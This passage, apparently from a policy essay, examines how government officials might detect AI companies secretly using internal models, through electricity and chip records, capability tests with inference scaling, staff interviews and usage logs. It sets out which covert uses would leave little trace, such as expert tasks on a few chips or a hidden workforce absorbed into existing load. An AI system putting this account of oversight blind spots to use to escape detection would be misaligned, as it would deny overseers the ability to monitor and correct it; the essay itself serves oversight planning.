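| A few expert tasks | 4 to 72 chips, or about 8 to 150 kW | None that officials could recognise |
| An automated workforce equal to 1 million people | About 42 to 420 MW | A large internal load that customers and declared training do not explain |
| Training a successor | Tens of megawatts for weeks, and much more at the frontier | A busy site or a rise in capacity, though much of the work may look like inference |

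The objection holds completely for the use of a model to find a serious flaw in widely used software. A few copies of an expert-level model could be enough, and this use would leave the weakest trace. Four chips would draw about 8 kW, similar to an electric car charger. Even if the work needed 100 times as much inference as usual, 400 chips would draw less than 1 MW.

An automated workforce is different because its value grows with its size. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's inference chips could run the equivalent of about 7 million human workers on tasks that AI could do, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. By the Beam figures, a workforce equal to 100,000 people would need 4 to 42 MW, which a company using 1,000 MW could easily fit within its existing use. A workforce of a million could need more than 100 MW, the amount that officials might miss even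 with good meters.

Automated researchers would also need compute for their experiments. OpenAI describes compute as one limit on research progress and reports that the number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August 2026. If AI agents proposed and ran many more experiments, the company's internal compute use would grow faster than the compute needed to run the agents alone.

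*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers whether outsiders would notice a company secretly using AI to accelerate its own research. The essay says someone might find far more inference compute than the company's public products could explain, but that this would probably be very hard because outsiders would have to know how much compute those products need. A government could estimate that from customer token counts, but it would still have to distinguish compute used by a hidden AI workforce from compute used for ordinary research.

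A company could also use a hidden model to train the next one. Ord describes a cycle that worked for AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. The program played better when it searched through possible moves than when it did not. Its developers trained it to predict the results of that search, which made it play better without searching, and then repeated the process. A developer could similarly have a language model work at length on difficult problems, then train a new model on its best answers.

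Producing the data can take a lot of power. Generating 23.8 trillion tokens, the amount used to pre-train Beam, within 90 days would take about 14 MW at the speed in the example. Post-training needs much less text, but the developer still has to do the new training. Ruiloba Portilla found that models are becoming smaller for the amount of data they learn from, and cheaper to run, which would make this cycle of generating data and training on it easier. Public data cannot show whether any company is already doing this with its language models.

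Further training is the use that outside records are best suited to detect, but officials would hardly be surprised to see it at a company that trains models all the time. They would know that the company was training something, but not that a hidden model was helping.

### Measuring capability directly

Officials can test a model to find out what it can do. Acharya and Delaney recommend that the government require companies to disclose more about their strongest internal models, and that CAISI extend its voluntary tests to earlier stages of development. A tester with access could measure a model's hacking, biology and research skills separately.

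The tests have to allow for inference scaling. *The Inference Gap* warns that a test with a fixed amount of inference can miss abilities that appear when the model reasons for longer. On the ARC-AGI puzzle test, for example, versions of o3 scored between 76 and 88 per cent depending on how much compute they used. Testers should raise the amount of inference until the score stops improving, and report the compute used alongside the score. Officials would then know how capable the model is and how many chips someone would need to run it at that level.

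A test covers only the models the company hands over. Interviews with staff can reveal others, particularly if officials ask for facts they can check, such as the names of models, when staff gained access and which teams use them. General statements that a model is astonishing are less useful. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that the public could easily dismiss them as hype. Interviews may become less informative if AI agents take over more of the research, because fewer employees will know about any one project.

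Usage logs can fill some of the gaps because they record what people do with a model. OpenAI published a chart showing that daily spending per researcher rose from about $150 in early July 2026 to about $600 in late August. Willison (2026) guessed that the steep rise in late July began when staff gained access to Astra. Higher spending does not necessarily mean heavier use, because a new model may cost more per token. The company's own logs would identify the model and settle the question.

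Logs can also contain evidence of capability. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded at tasks of different lengths. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An official could use such figures to tell whether an internal model was working like an assistant or an independent researcher. OpenAI cautions that its measurements are preliminary and cover most, but not all, of its agent use.

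Officials could first use chip counts to choose which companies to test. They could then decide when to visit by looking for a long period of heavy use at a large site or a sharp rise in internal computing. Once inside, they could check the company's logs against its electricity use.

Suppose the logs show internal models of Beam's size generating 100 billion tokens a day. At 19 billion tokens a day per megawatt, that work would need about 5 MW. If the chips supposedly doing it draw 50 MW, officials should ask what the other 45 MW is used for. They would first need to measure the company's own models, because speed varies widely with the model and the length of each task.

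This check would not expose a model running on four chips. Officials would do better to ask for a list of the company's large training runs, compare it with the compute records, and request access to the model that each run produced. Some runs will have failed, and a company may have made a strong model with a modest run that is not on the list. But a company that can run its best model on four chips probably needed thousands to train it, so officials are much more likely to find the training run than to catch the model in use.
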